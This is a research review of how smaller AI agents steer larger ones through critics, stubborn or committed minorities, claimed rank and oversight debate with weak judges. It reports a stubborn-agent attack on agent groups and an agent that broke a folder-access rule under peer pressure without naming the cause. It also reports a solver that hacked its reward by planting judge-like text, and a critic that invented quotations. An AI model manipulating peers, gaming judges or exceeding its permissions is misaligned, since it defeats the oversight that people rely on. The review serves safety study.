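*p* = *o*(*v*) / [*o*(*v*) + *o*(τ)], where *o*(*v*) = *v*/(1 − *v*)

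and τ is a threshold that the operator sets. With a priority of 0.6 and a threshold of 0.8, the odds are 1.5 and 4, and the agent intervenes 27% of the time. Raising the threshold makes interventions rarer without any retraining.

If the steering agent intervenes, it reasons at length and writes a note of one to three sentences. According to its prompt, the note should be something the search agent can use immediately, such as an exact search query. The search agent sees the note, along with an instruction to follow it, for only one action.

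For training, the software returns to situations from earlier attempts. The steering agent writes four notes for each situation, and the search agent finishes the task twice with each note and twice without one. A note earns positive credit if its results beat the group average, which includes the attempts without a note. The same attempts train the yes-or-no judgment. For each situation, the software calculates how far the four notes moved the result on average, in either direction, and the steering agent learns to rank situations by that number. It therefore learns where a note matters, including where a bad note would do harm.

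Shen and colleagues used Qwen3-8B as the steering agent and Qwen2.5-7B as the search agent. The steering agent gave about one note per question, and the average answer score over seven sets of questions rose from 42.7 to 49.4. Notes from the untrained steering agent added only 1.8 points. The score was about 45.9 when the steering agent was trained instead to write a plan at the start, and about 44.9 when it was trained to review the final answer.

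The yes-or-no judgment takes about 0.3 seconds, while a note takes about 30 seconds. Notes at the highest frequency raised the gain to 17.1 points, but they would add about three minutes to a question with six steps.

Another version of the steering agent supervised a team with a planner, two searchers, a verifier and a summarizer. It could attach a note to a message between members or send the message back. When the untrained agent did this at every handoff, it lowered the score by 7.1 points and raised the number of turns from 9.2 to 24.1. The trained agent raised the score by 5.3 points and needed 11.9 turns.

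These results are weaker evidence that small agents can steer larger ones. Shen and colleagues chose Qwen3-8B because it was stronger than the search agent, so much of the gain could come from a better model suggesting the searches. The only clearly larger model they steered was Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters. Its score rose from 35.3 to 41.3, but Phi-4 on its own was worse at this task than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen.

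### Small critics

Polezhaev and colleagues provide a better test of the effect of size. They trained a 4-billion-parameter critic to comment on an agent's work partway through a task, using only the final result as the reward. The agent was another 4-billion-parameter Qwen model during training, and the critic then advised larger models. The table shows accuracy (%) on MuSiQue, whose questions require two to four linked facts, when the agent could search 20 supplied passages.

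| Model doing the task | No critic | Untrained 4B critic | Kimi K3 as critic | Trained 4B critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 21.6 | 23.3 | 29.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 28.4 | 34.8 | 36.0 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 46.6 | 45.3 | 41.1 | 55.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 38.6 | 34.4 | 30.2 | 51.0 |

The trained critic helped every model and was a better critic than Kimi K3, a far stronger model. It helped partly by correcting the models' habits. In a separate web-search test, the small model tended to stop before it had enough evidence and gained most from advice to search for something specific. Qwen3.8-27B tended to keep searching after finding the answer and gained most from advice to stop.

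The size of Kimi K3's gain is probably partly due to the test conditions. Without a critic, it scored below a 27-billion-parameter model, which suggests that the short 8,192-token context limit and the exact-match scoring held it back. When the agents had to search all of Wikipedia, the critic added 6.2 points for Kimi K3 but only 0.8 for each of the two larger Qwen models.

Small critics also help with long programming tasks. In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained critics with 4 and 8 billion parameters to comment every 5 or 10 steps on the work of six larger coding agents. Both critics first learned to imitate Claude Opus 4.6, and the 4-billion-parameter one then learned from pairs of better and worse critiques chosen by a judge model. With a critic's comments, the share of software issues the agents resolved rose by 5.6 to 16.0 percentage points, and by 14.4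 points for a model with 120 billion parameters.

Gandhi and colleagues trained useful critics without rewarding them for the final outcome. The critics also reduced the total cost for some agents by helping them finish in fewer steps. For a 20-billion-parameter agent, the cost per issue fell from $0.07 to $0.03.

### When checking is easier than producing

A small model can help a larger one if noticing a mistake takes less ability than avoiding it. In competition programming, for example, a correct program has to work on every permitted input, but a critic can show that a program is wrong with a single input on which it fails.

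This advantage depends on what the critic can observe. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder solved 7.9% of a set of hard problems. It solved 8.4% after criticizing its own programs, and 11.8% when it also saw the results of running them. *Critique-RL* (2025), which also trains a separate critic, similarly notes that strong models struggle to criticize without an external check. Reinforcement learning partly made up for the missing test results in the first study, where a trained critic that could not run the programs also raised the score to 11.8%.

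Five rounds of criticism from the same critic raised GPT-4o's score from 20.6% to 25.5%, while five rounds of self-criticism didn't raise it at all. The critic's feedback turned 7.9% of all programs from wrong to right and 3.0% from right to wrong. It fixed about 10% of the wrong programs and broke about 15% of the right ones, which helped only because most programs started out wrong. On easier problems, where GPT-4o started at 77.7%, the critic led to far fewer changes and the score rose by 0.3 points. On a third set of problems, an untrained critic did slightly better than the trained one.

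Translation from Kalamang offers no such advantage, because a critic can't check whether an English sentence matches a Kalamang one without the vocabulary and grammar needed to translate it. Asawa and colleagues' adviser helped there because it had learned something about the language in training that the cheap model hadn't. GPT-5 had already learned most of it, so the gain was only 1.6 points, compared with 12.7 for the cheap model.

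### Ignored advice and harmful advice

A larger model may not consult its guide when the choice is left to it, and then the guide can't help. When Asawa and colleagues let frontier models decide when to ask for advice, they rarely asked. Polezhaev and colleagues also let the larger model decide, and it usually asked once. However, their prompt called the critic that gave the advice "a very important tool" and suggested at least one request. The models followed most of the critic's advice at least partly.

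Ignored advice also distorts the critic's training, because the critic gets credit when the larger model ignores a bad critique and succeeds anyway. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) rewards a critique only if it identifies a real weakness, the larger model follows it, and the revision improves in that respect.

A more common problem is that the larger model follows bad advice. An untrained adviser lowered the cheap model's accuracy on tax returns by almost 13 points. Qwen3.8-27B's success rate on airline customer service fell from 74.4% to 62.5% when Kimi K3 was its critic. In one case, Kimi K3 told the agent to book a $216 route without asking for further confirmation, although a $207 route was available. These losses are also evidence of steering, and they show that a capable model isn't necessarily a good adviser.

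Training a critic reduces the risk that its advice will lower the larger model's accuracy, but doesn't eliminate it. One of the two critics trained on MuSiQue lowered Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy on web research from 48.8% to 44.5%, although that difference could be due to chance. The timing of advice also affects accuracy. Qwen3-4B scored 21.6% on MuSiQue without advice, 17.8% when advice came at the third step, and 30.9% when it came at the fourth.

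### Guides that do the task themselves

An outcome reward doesn't distinguish advice from answers. If the larger model copies any complete solution it receives, a correct solution always earns the maximum score, so a hint can't earn more. Polezhaev and colleagues found that after a few hundred training steps on mathematics problems, the critic increasingly wrote solutions for the other model to follow.

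A small critic can earn its reward by solving the task itself and giving the larger model the answer, but this defeats the purpose of a guide. The pair can then solve only what the critic can solve, and the critic learns little that would help a different partner. This shortcut is harder on tasks that require further searches or actions, because the critic doesn't yet have the information it needs to answer.

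A critic can still take the shortcut of giving the answer itself. The critic's prompt for MuSiQue included an instruction not to answer the question, yet some of the critic's advice in the web research examples was just the final answer. Gandhi and colleagues tried to prevent this by training their critics only on high-level comments, without specific commands or code.

### Moving to a new larger model

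Most of the guides described here remained somewhat useful with models other than the ones they were trained with. This matters because a guide that worked only with its training partner would need retraining for every new model. Asawa and colleagues' software adviser, trained with Gemini 2.5 Flash, reduced GPT-5's average number of steps from 8.1 to 7.1 without lowering its repair rate.

How well a guide transfers to a new model depends on whether that model has the weaknesses the guide learned to correct. Polezhaev and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B itself on MuSiQue until it stopped improving, at 49.7%. A critic trained with the original version raised this only to 51.7%, while one trained with the improved version raised it to 63.6%. An old guide may therefore help little when a model no longer makes the old mistakes, even if a new guide could still help.

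Some apparent transfer comes from the format of the advice. When Li and colleagues' guide summarized users' histories for Gemini 1.5 Flash, that model's accuracy at tagging films rose from 36.8% to 50.4%. Summaries the guide wrote before its preference training worked just as well, at 50.5%.

### Better performance or different aims

Most of these guides change how well the larger model does a task it was already working on. The critic's advice to stop searching, for example, serves the same goal as the search. The influence ends when the advice leaves the larger model's context.

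In Asawa and colleagues' experiments with hidden preferences, the adviser came closer to changing the larger model's aim. Each of 100 users wanted reviews of a particular length, which the prompt didn't mention. The adviser learned these lengths from the reviews' scores and passed them to GPT-4o mini, which raised the average score from 0.62 to 0.85 out of 1. A prompt that listed every user's preference raised it to only 0.63. The advice gave the model a target length for each user, but the broader aim was still to please the user.

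Developers determine which goals the guide promotes by choosing its reward. In the software task, a successful repair earned a reward of 0.875 if it took 10 steps and 0.625 if it took 30, while a failure earned nothing. The guide therefore pushed the larger model to finish in fewer steps, which was not a goal of the larger model's original task. A developer could use the same method to reward more sales or fewer safety violations.

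The advice never conflicted with the larger models' instructions, however, so the fact that they followed it is only weak evidence that a guide could steer a model with a different goal.

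## How numbers, network position and status multiply a small agent's influence

A guide model gains influence because its advice tends to help. An agent can also gain influence by refusing to change its position, whether that position is right or wrong. This influence grows if many agents do the same, if other agents hear from them often, or if they seem to have authority.

Most of the evidence comes from groups of agents that all run on the same model, so applying it to small agents among larger ones is an inference. The inference is safest when the influential agent only repeats a fixed position, because that takes almost no ability.

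### Why stubbornness can replace ability

The DeGroot model, named after the statistician Morris DeGroot, treats an opinion as a number. In each round, everyone moves to a weighted average of the opinions they hear, including their own. Suppose every agent starts at 0, meaning certain that a claim is false, except for one agent fixed at 1. Each ordinary agent gives the fixed agent 10% of the weight and divides the rest among itself and the other ordinary agents, who all hold the same opinion *x*. Its next opinion is

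0.9*x* + 0.1.

The gap between *x* and 1 shrinks by a tenth each round, so the opinion after *t* rounds is 1 − 0.9ᵗ, or about 0.52 after 7 rounds and 0.90 after 22. If the others gave the fixed agent only 1% of the weight, they would need 69 rounds to get halfway. They would still approach 1, because the fixed agent is the only one that never averages.

In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, agents also hold on to part of their first view. If the ordinary agents always keep 20% of the weight on their starting opinion of 0, their next opinion is 0.8 × (0.9*x* + 0.1), which settles at about 0.29. The amount of trust in the fixed agent now affects where the group ends up, as well as how fast it gets there. If the others gave the fixed agent 1% of their trust instead of 10%, they would move only to about 0.04.

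Language models exchange reasons rather than numbers, and *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) objects that averaging models leave this reasoning out. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues tested how much that matters in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026). They had agents discuss multiple-choice questions for ten rounds and report in each round how likely they thought each answer was. The Friedkin–Johnsen equations, fitted to these reports, explained 85–98% of the variation in them, depending on the model and the task. When fitted to only the first seven rounds and used to predict the last three, the equations explained 77–97% of the variation in those three.

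CISPA, a German cybersecurity research centre, announced this work on 21 September 2026. In idw's *When Stubbornness Becomes a Security Problem* (2026), Abedini describes an open network where one provider configures its agent to push the group toward a decision that benefits the provider. The agent uses only normal channels and doesn't change other agents' instructions, so defences against hijacked instructions would not stop it.

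### A stubborn agent at the centre

Abedini and colleagues also tested where a stubborn agent does the most harm. In groups of six, they instructed one agent to defend a randomly chosen wrong answer and rebut the others. They counted how many ordinary agents started with the right answer and finished with a wrong one, using only questions that the group got right without the stubborn agent.

| Attacker's position | Average opinion of the others in the model | Attack success in the experiments |
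|---|---|---|
| Centre of a star | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Network where everyone is connected | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Outer point of a star | 0.28 | 0.24 |

The middle column continues the example above, in which each agent puts 20% of the weight on its first view and splits the rest equally among the agents it can hear. The column isn't fitted to the experiments and measures something different, so only the order of the rows is comparable.

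In a star network, the outer agents receive messages only from the central agent, so an attacker at the centre is their only source. An attacker at an outer point can reach the others only through the central agent, which mixes its message with everyone else's. This is consistent with Ju and colleagues' experiment, in which an insider at an outer point of a star with a stubborn central agent failed.

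Every agent in Abedini and colleagues' experiments had about the same ability as the attacker, and some prompts made the attacker persuasive as well as stubborn, so the experiments don't show how a weak attacker would do. But the equations have no term for ability, which means ability matters only if it changes how much weight the other agents give the attacker. An honest agent that is often wrong and never reconsiders would distort the group's decision in the same way.

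Making every agent more stubborn limits the damage but makes agreement harder to reach. Abedini and colleagues prefer to test the agents occasionally on questions with known answers and give less weight to agents that do badly. They report that this also works against attackers that adapt to it. It should reduce the influence of any weak agent, malicious or not, if the test questions resemble those the agent is unreliable on.

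### Conventions and critical mass

Some group decisions have no right answer and only require everyone to choose the same thing, like which side of the road to drive on. AI agents already form conventions of this kind. *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes a simulated world where agents began calling independent reviewers "cold hands". Other agents were soon using the term without explanation, although nobody had told them to invent terms.

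Researchers study this process with the naming game, in which two agents meet and each chooses one of the available words. Both gain if the words match and lose a little if they don't. Agents remember only their last few encounters and never see the whole population. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) found that populations of language models still settle on one word. A population can also favour a word even when its individual members show no preference for it.

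Ashery and colleagues then added a committed minority of agents that always use the other word. The whole population switches to that word only once the minority exceeds a certain share, called the critical mass.

A moderate increase in the committed minority can have a large effect. Suppose agents remember their last five encounters and consider switching when at least three of them were with committed agents. If 10% of the population is committed and everyone meets at random, fewer than 1% of ordinary agents reach that threshold at any time. If 25% is committed, about 10% do, and those that switch then expose others to the new word. Real models don't follow such a fixed rule, but they also respond to what they remember of recent encounters.

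The critical mass Ashery and colleagues observed ranged from 2% in a population of Llama 3 70B agents to 67% in one of Llama 2 70B agents. Both models have 70 billion parameters, so parameter count can't explain the difference. Much of it came from how strongly each model preferred one word to the other. In some populations of Llama 3.1 70B agents, the preference was strong enough that the population abandoned the weaker word without any committed agents.

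For comparison, an experiment with human groups found a critical mass of 25%, and theoretical models give 10–40% depending on their assumptions. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cautions that social simulations with language models are still unreliable because the agents behave inconsistently and have their own biases. A threshold measured in one population therefore doesn't reliably predict the threshold in another.

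### Where the committed agents sit

In those experiments, any agent could meet any other. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) placed agents in networks where each could meet only its neighbours. Running 10,000 live models would have cost too much, so they used choice probabilities that earlier researchers had extracted from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4. Each population used one model's probabilities.

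Agents in their most uneven network averaged 8.6 links, but most had fewer and a few hubs had dozens. The researchers started each population in agreement on one word, then committed some agents to the other word and looked for the smallest committed share that overturned the agreement in at least half the runs. They placed the committed agents at the hubs, at random or at the least connected positions.

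The table gives the median critical mass over all models and word pairs. It also shows how often an ordinary agent's next partner would be a committed one, estimated from the distribution of links.

| Position of committed agents | Uneven network: critical mass (%) | Partner is committed (%) | More even network: critical mass (%) | Partner is committed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubs | 3 | 16 | 6 | 13 |
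| Random | 16 | 16 | 13 | 13 |
| Least connected | 35 | 17 | 15 | 13 |

In each network, the population tipped at about the same rate of contact with committed agents, wherever those agents were placed. Hubs therefore seem to matter because other agents meet them often, rather than because each encounter with them has more influence. However, the match is only between medians, which combine very different cases. For hubs in the uneven network, for example, the mean critical mass was 9%, three times the median.

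Central positions also help agents that aren't language models. *The Naming Game in Social Networks* (2010) found that well-connected committed agents did much better than the same number of agents chosen at random, although adding more beyond a certain number was not worthwhile.

A minority could often sway a population more easily when each agent had few partners than when everyone could meet. Overturning Phi-4's preferred word took a 29% minority when everyone could meet but 13% when each agent had four partners. Overturning Llama's took 24% when everyone could meet and 31% with four partners, so a developer would need to test the particular model and network.

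All of these games had two words. Passaro and colleagues cite a September 2026 paper by Flint and others, *Indirect tipping*, which found that with more than two conventions, a population can move from one to another indirectly, and that this changes how hard an attack is. For example, if moving a population directly from A to C took a 40% minority, but moving it from A to B and from B to C took 10% each, a 10% minority could move it to C in two steps. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou raised a similar possibility for a single model that accepts one plausible change of answer after another.

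The committed agents in these simulations followed fixed rules, so a small model could play the same role. But agents in a naming game gain by using the same word as their partners, so a large model has little reason to consider how capable its partner is.

### Groups trapped by conformity

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, nothing rewarded agents for agreeing. The experimenters repeatedly picked one agent from a group of 50 copies of a model, showed it a list of the others' opinions, and asked which of two opinions it wanted to support. The topics included energy, immigration, and cats versus dogs.

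Let *m* be the balance of opinion, from −1 if everyone supports the second option to 1 if everyone supports the first. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the probability of choosing the first option closely followed

*P*(*m*) = ½{tanh[β(*m* + *h*)] + 1},

where β measures how strongly the model follows the majority and *h* measures its own preference. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so *P* rises from 0 to 1 as support for the first option grows.

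If β is large enough and *h* small enough, a group that starts with a majority for the option its model is biased against can keep that majority. With β = 2, for example, this can happen if *h* is below about 0.27. Just under that limit, a model would choose the option it favors about 74% of the time when its peers were evenly split, but the group could still keep its majority for the other option. This was possible for more than 60% of the opinion pairs tested with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 30% with GPT-5 mini.

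Stubborn agents can push a group into the trap. With β = 2 and 50 ordinary agents that all start on one side, in theory it takes about 10 stubborn agents to tip the group if the model has no preference. That number falls to 6 if the model leans slightly toward the stubborn agents' side (*h* = 0.1) and rises to 15 if it leans equally far the other way. In practice, De Marzo and colleagues found that fewer than one stubborn agent per ten ordinary ones was sometimes enough.

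The new majority can last after the stubborn agents leave. In one group of 50 Gemma agents, 35 stubborn agents changed the majority view on a question about gender, and the change lasted. On energy, the group returned to preferring renewables even after exposure to 225 stubborn agents. A strong enough preference can therefore protect a group against a temporary minority of any size.

The agents in this setup were probably easier to move because they could not see their own previous opinion and so had no earlier view to defend. Hiding the receiver's earlier answer had a similar effect on Qwen 72B in Laustsen and colleagues' experiments. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, agents with no attachment to their first view eventually give way completely to others' influence.

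All the agents in each group ran on the same model, so applying the result to small agents is again an inference. The inference is fairly strong because the ordinary agents saw only a random name and an opinion for each peer, and couldn't tell a weak peer from a strong one. De Marzo and colleagues also report that more capable models follow the majority more closely, so a larger model may resist a majority less on questions like these.

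The pattern is different for questions with right answers. Soffer and colleagues found that models that could reliably solve a set of tasks went along with a wrong, unanimous group only 10.4% of the time, compared with 32% for people in Solomon Asch's 1951 experiment. Each model conformed most on the tasks that were hardest for it. Numbers therefore seem to matter most when a model has no good way to work out the answer itself.

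The number of agents may matter less than the share that seems to support a view. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), GPT-4o-mini agents that privately opposed a policy made up 80% of each group and discussed the policy with its supporters. Conformity stayed at 55–65% in groups of 10 to 40. The prompts must have increased conformity, because they told dissenters that the group favoured the policy and asked them to fit in. But the result also shows how a false impression of consensus can outweigh an actual majority.

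De Marzo and colleagues point out that an agent can create such an impression by posting more often than others. Small models have an advantage here because many of them can run for the price of one large model, and each can post as often as the platform allows.

### Eight reversals and a frontier model

Check Point, a security company, has directly tested how the number of peers affects a frontier model. In *Peer pressure works on AI agents* (Laurmaa, 2026), an agent in a finance team had to complete a report that needed a file from a folder it was forbidden to open. It could follow the rule by reporting that it was blocked. Ten scripted teammates posted updates on a shared board.

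Direct persuasion made the agent less likely to open the folder. It did so in 33% of runs without pressure, compared with 11% when teammates insisted that the restriction had been lifted, 9% when they argued that the benefits outweighed the cost, and 17% when one asked for a favour in return for earlier help.

The agent responded very differently to its teammates' actions. Some teammates first posted that they would obey the rule, then reported that they had reconsidered and opened the folder. They gave no reasons and didn't ask the agent to do the same. The agent broke the rule in 44% of runs with no such reversals and in 98% of runs with eight. In over 400 violations, it never named a teammate as a reason, so a reviewer who relied on its explanations would have missed the influence.

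The gap in ability is clearest in this case because the teammates were only text written in advance, and small agents could post the same messages. But the experimenters had adjusted the task so that the agent started out undecided, and it might have obeyed a firmer rule. Teammates who reported opening the folder also told the agent that this was possible and that nothing bad had happened to them. The test therefore can't show whether the agent was conforming or had reasonably guessed that the rule was no longer enforced.

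### Rank and claimed expertise

A weak agent might also gain influence by claiming a high rank. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) gave pairs of agents roles such as school principal and teacher, or head chef and sous chef. In some conversations, one agent tried to change the other's mind. In others, one agent made an unsafe request that the other should have refused. The table shows how much the success rates rose when the agent making the attempt had the higher rank.

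| Model | Rise in persuasion (points) | Rise in harmful compliance (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.9 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.1 | 2.0 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 6.4 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5 | 2.5 | 2.2 |

Rank affected persuasion less in the larger models, but its effect on compliance with harmful requests did not shrink with model size. All of these effects are modest. For example, GPT-5 agents complied with 5.2% of unsafe requests from subordinates and 7.4% of those from superiors. Vijjini and colleagues report results for one model at a time, so they don't show whether a small model's claim to be the principal would influence a larger one.

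In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, Barkett (2026) combined a difference in rank with a difference in ability. Two models rated the sentiment of film reviews, saw each other's ratings and could revise their own. The prompts called one model a "senior expert and team leader" and the other a "junior trainee". A model counted as deferring if it moved its rating toward its partner's.

When both agents ran on GPT-4.1 nano, the junior deferred in 59% of trials and the senior in 24%, so the label alone made a large difference. Barkett then paired GPT-4.1 nano with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model. The weaker model deferred in about 78% of trials whatever its rank. GPT-4.1 nano deferred in 37% of trials when it was the senior and in about 75% when the weaker model was.

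Barkett interprets the false title as a failure, despite the apparent doubling of the weak model's influence, because both models readily deferred to each other and the senior label mainly made the stronger one keep its own answer. If so, a small agent gains little by calling itself an expert, while a developer could protect a large model by telling it that it is the senior partner. This would also make the large model less likely to accept a correction from the small one.

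The measure is also loose, since it counts even a small step toward the partner's rating as deference, and two models that both move may only be compromising. Neither model is close to the most capable available. In Batra and colleagues' experiments, a track record had more influence than a title. In a system that keeps such records, a small agent could gain influence by being right on easy questions, then use it on a question where it is wrong.

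## Can a weaker system use this influence to oversee a stronger one?

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. One possible supervisor is an older or smaller model that developers trust more than their newest one. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) describes oversight as understanding what a system is doing and controlling it. A small trusted agent could help with this as a judge, a critic or a participant.

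A judge gives a verdict on the larger model's work that determines a training reward or whether the work is approved. A critic looks for flaws and reports them to people, who decide what to do. A participant works alongside the larger model and tries to change its behavior by talking to it, as the cooperative seed agents did.

Judges and critics get their power from whoever acts on their reports, so a larger model can't escape a low score by disregarding it. A participant's power, however, depends on how much the larger model responds to it. Laustsen and colleagues found that receiving models vary widely in susceptibility, so a participant that works well with one model may fail with its replacement.

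### Oversight debate and its central assumption

A weak judge may miss the mistakes of a stronger model. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed helping the judge by having two equally strong models debate each other. Both models answer the same question and take turns making short statements, and then the judge picks a winner. One model wins only if the other loses, so each has a reason to expose the other's false claims. The proposal assumes that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

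In one example, two models debate where the judge should go on holiday. One suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The model arguing for Alaska objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the other replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to know any of this beforehand. Each side makes only its best reply, so the debate never covers beaches or the weather, and even a complicated question can lead to a short debate.

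Another example shows why this could work when the judge is far weaker than the debaters. Suppose a model claims to know how many prime numbers there are below 2²⁰, which is about a million. It must also give the count for each half of that range. If the total is wrong, at least one of these counts is wrong too, and the opponent says which. They then divide that half in the same way. After 20 divisions, a single number is left, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. In principle, a judge that can do only quick calculations could settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes problems far too slow for the judge to solve alone.

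Debate fails if the opponent can't find the false part of an argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes how a dishonest debater could split its case into many steps, only one of them false, so that neither side can tell which. In the proposed remedy, the opponent estimates how likely each step is to be true instead of naming the false one.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes debates that an honest side can win with a modest amount of computation, even if its opponent uses vastly more. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that the judge may need to inspect only a small part of the transcript. These proofs assume that the judge checks its part correctly, which a language model may not do.

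### The first results with weak judges

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge could not. The paper compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge can ask it questions. The table shows how often the judge chose the correct answer from two options.

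| Help for the judge | Model as judge (%) | Person as judge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 60 |
| Consultancy | 54 | 78 |
| Debate | 76 | 88 |

The judges in this experiment were weaker mainly because they hadn't read the story. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added tasks such as mathematics and logic, where judge and debaters had the same information. Debate beat consultancy on every task, but on the tasks without hidden information, debate gave weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone.

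Kenton and colleagues also let the consultant choose which answer to defend. Judges were equally convinced whether it chose the right answer or the wrong one. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a judge in consultancy, so this situation is common outside experiments.

### What current models do as judges

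*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) adds evidence on when debate helps. A model solved a programming or logic problem and defended its solution, and a second copy of the model, acting as a critic, agreed or disagreed. A weaker judge then decided whether the solution was right. The baseline was the same procedure without the critic.

The table shows how much the critic changed the judge's score, which gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions. The last column shows the share of correct verdicts for which the judge had done its own checking, first without the critic and then with it.

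| Solver and critic | Judge | Problems the judge solves alone (%) | Change in score (points) | Judge checked for itself (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 65.2 | +14.0 | 99 → 98 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 12.5 | +14.0 | 88 → 91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.8 | +15.7 | 100 → 100 |
| gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | 59.0 | +1.4 | 82 → 31 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 52.0 | −0.2 | 67 → 53 |

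Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairings where debate didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarized the disagreement instead of checking it. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and the first gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. The 4-billion-parameter judge, the only small one by this report's definition, gained nothing from debate.

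Where the critic did help, further rounds of argument after its first message changed almost nothing. It helped mostly by leading judges to reject wrong solutions, which small judges tend to accept. According to *SLMJury* (2026), the three best small judges had 8 to 14 billion parameters, and 60–65% of their errors came from accepting wrong answers. If such a judge sets the rewards, these errors reward the larger model for flawed work.

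Weak judges might do better if the stronger models cooperated. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. Compared with debate, this raised accuracy by 6.3% on average for the weakest judge but lowered it by 3.7% and 2.8% for two stronger judges. Cooperation also removes some of the protection that debate offers, because two strong models could agree on something false.

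People seem to benefit from debate more consistently than weak models do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 on little-known developments in science and technology. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, although guessing between the two options would score 50%. Among the model judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Debate gave no comparable gain in most of the other tests with models.

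Combining human judges in a weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but Carro and colleagues found no panel method that significantly improved the models' accuracy. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) suggests that adding model judges helps little because they make similar errors. On one test, the errors of Qwen3 judges running on the same model had a correlation ρ of 0.94 to 0.97. By a standard formula, *n* judges are equivalent to *n*/[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] independent ones, so nine judges with a correlation of 0.95 are equivalent to about 1.05. Panels that mixed model families also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent.

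Human judges have weaknesses that debaters could exploit. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., 2026), 369 people judged debates about detective stories. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, fallacies, extra length or a misleading early framing. These tactics moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward that side, whether it accused the real culprit or an innocent suspect. The true effect may be smaller, because the researchers kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one model in a preliminary test. The effects might also partly cancel out if both sides used the tactics.

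### Training a stronger model against a weak judge

Oversight debate is mainly meant for training models, but none of those experiments trained one. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed fixed throughout training and judged each solution eight times. The reward was the share of verdicts in the solver's favour.

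Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text written to look as if it came from the judge or a critic. The judge's replies shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. The judge stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the real answers. Accuracy then held steady, which matters more than the higher peak because a developer without the right answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop training at that point.

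Debate needed some adjustments to work. Without a word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length, so Kenton and colleagues limited it to 150 words. When they weakened the judge further, the critic bluffed and invented quotations. Letting the solver reply to the critic partly made up for the weaker judge.

They also tested whether the reward could override a model's instructions. The solver was told to give wrong answers and at first did so, but by the end of training it was solving problems about as well as a solver without that instruction. Reward also overrode a good instruction. The critic was told to confirm correct solutions but learned to look for faults in every solution. A judge can therefore change a larger model's behaviour without persuading it, but the result is whatever behaviour the reward reinforces.

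However, an instruction in a prompt is much easier to override than a goal a model acquired in training. The capability gap in this experiment was also modest, since the judge could solve 66.7% of the problems itself. According to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), a developer relying on debate for safety would have to show that the model has become good at debating, that success in debate makes it mostly honest, that it stays honest after release, and that the setting where it is used can tolerate some errors. Correct answers in mathematics are only limited evidence of honesty.

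### How oversight changes with the capability gap

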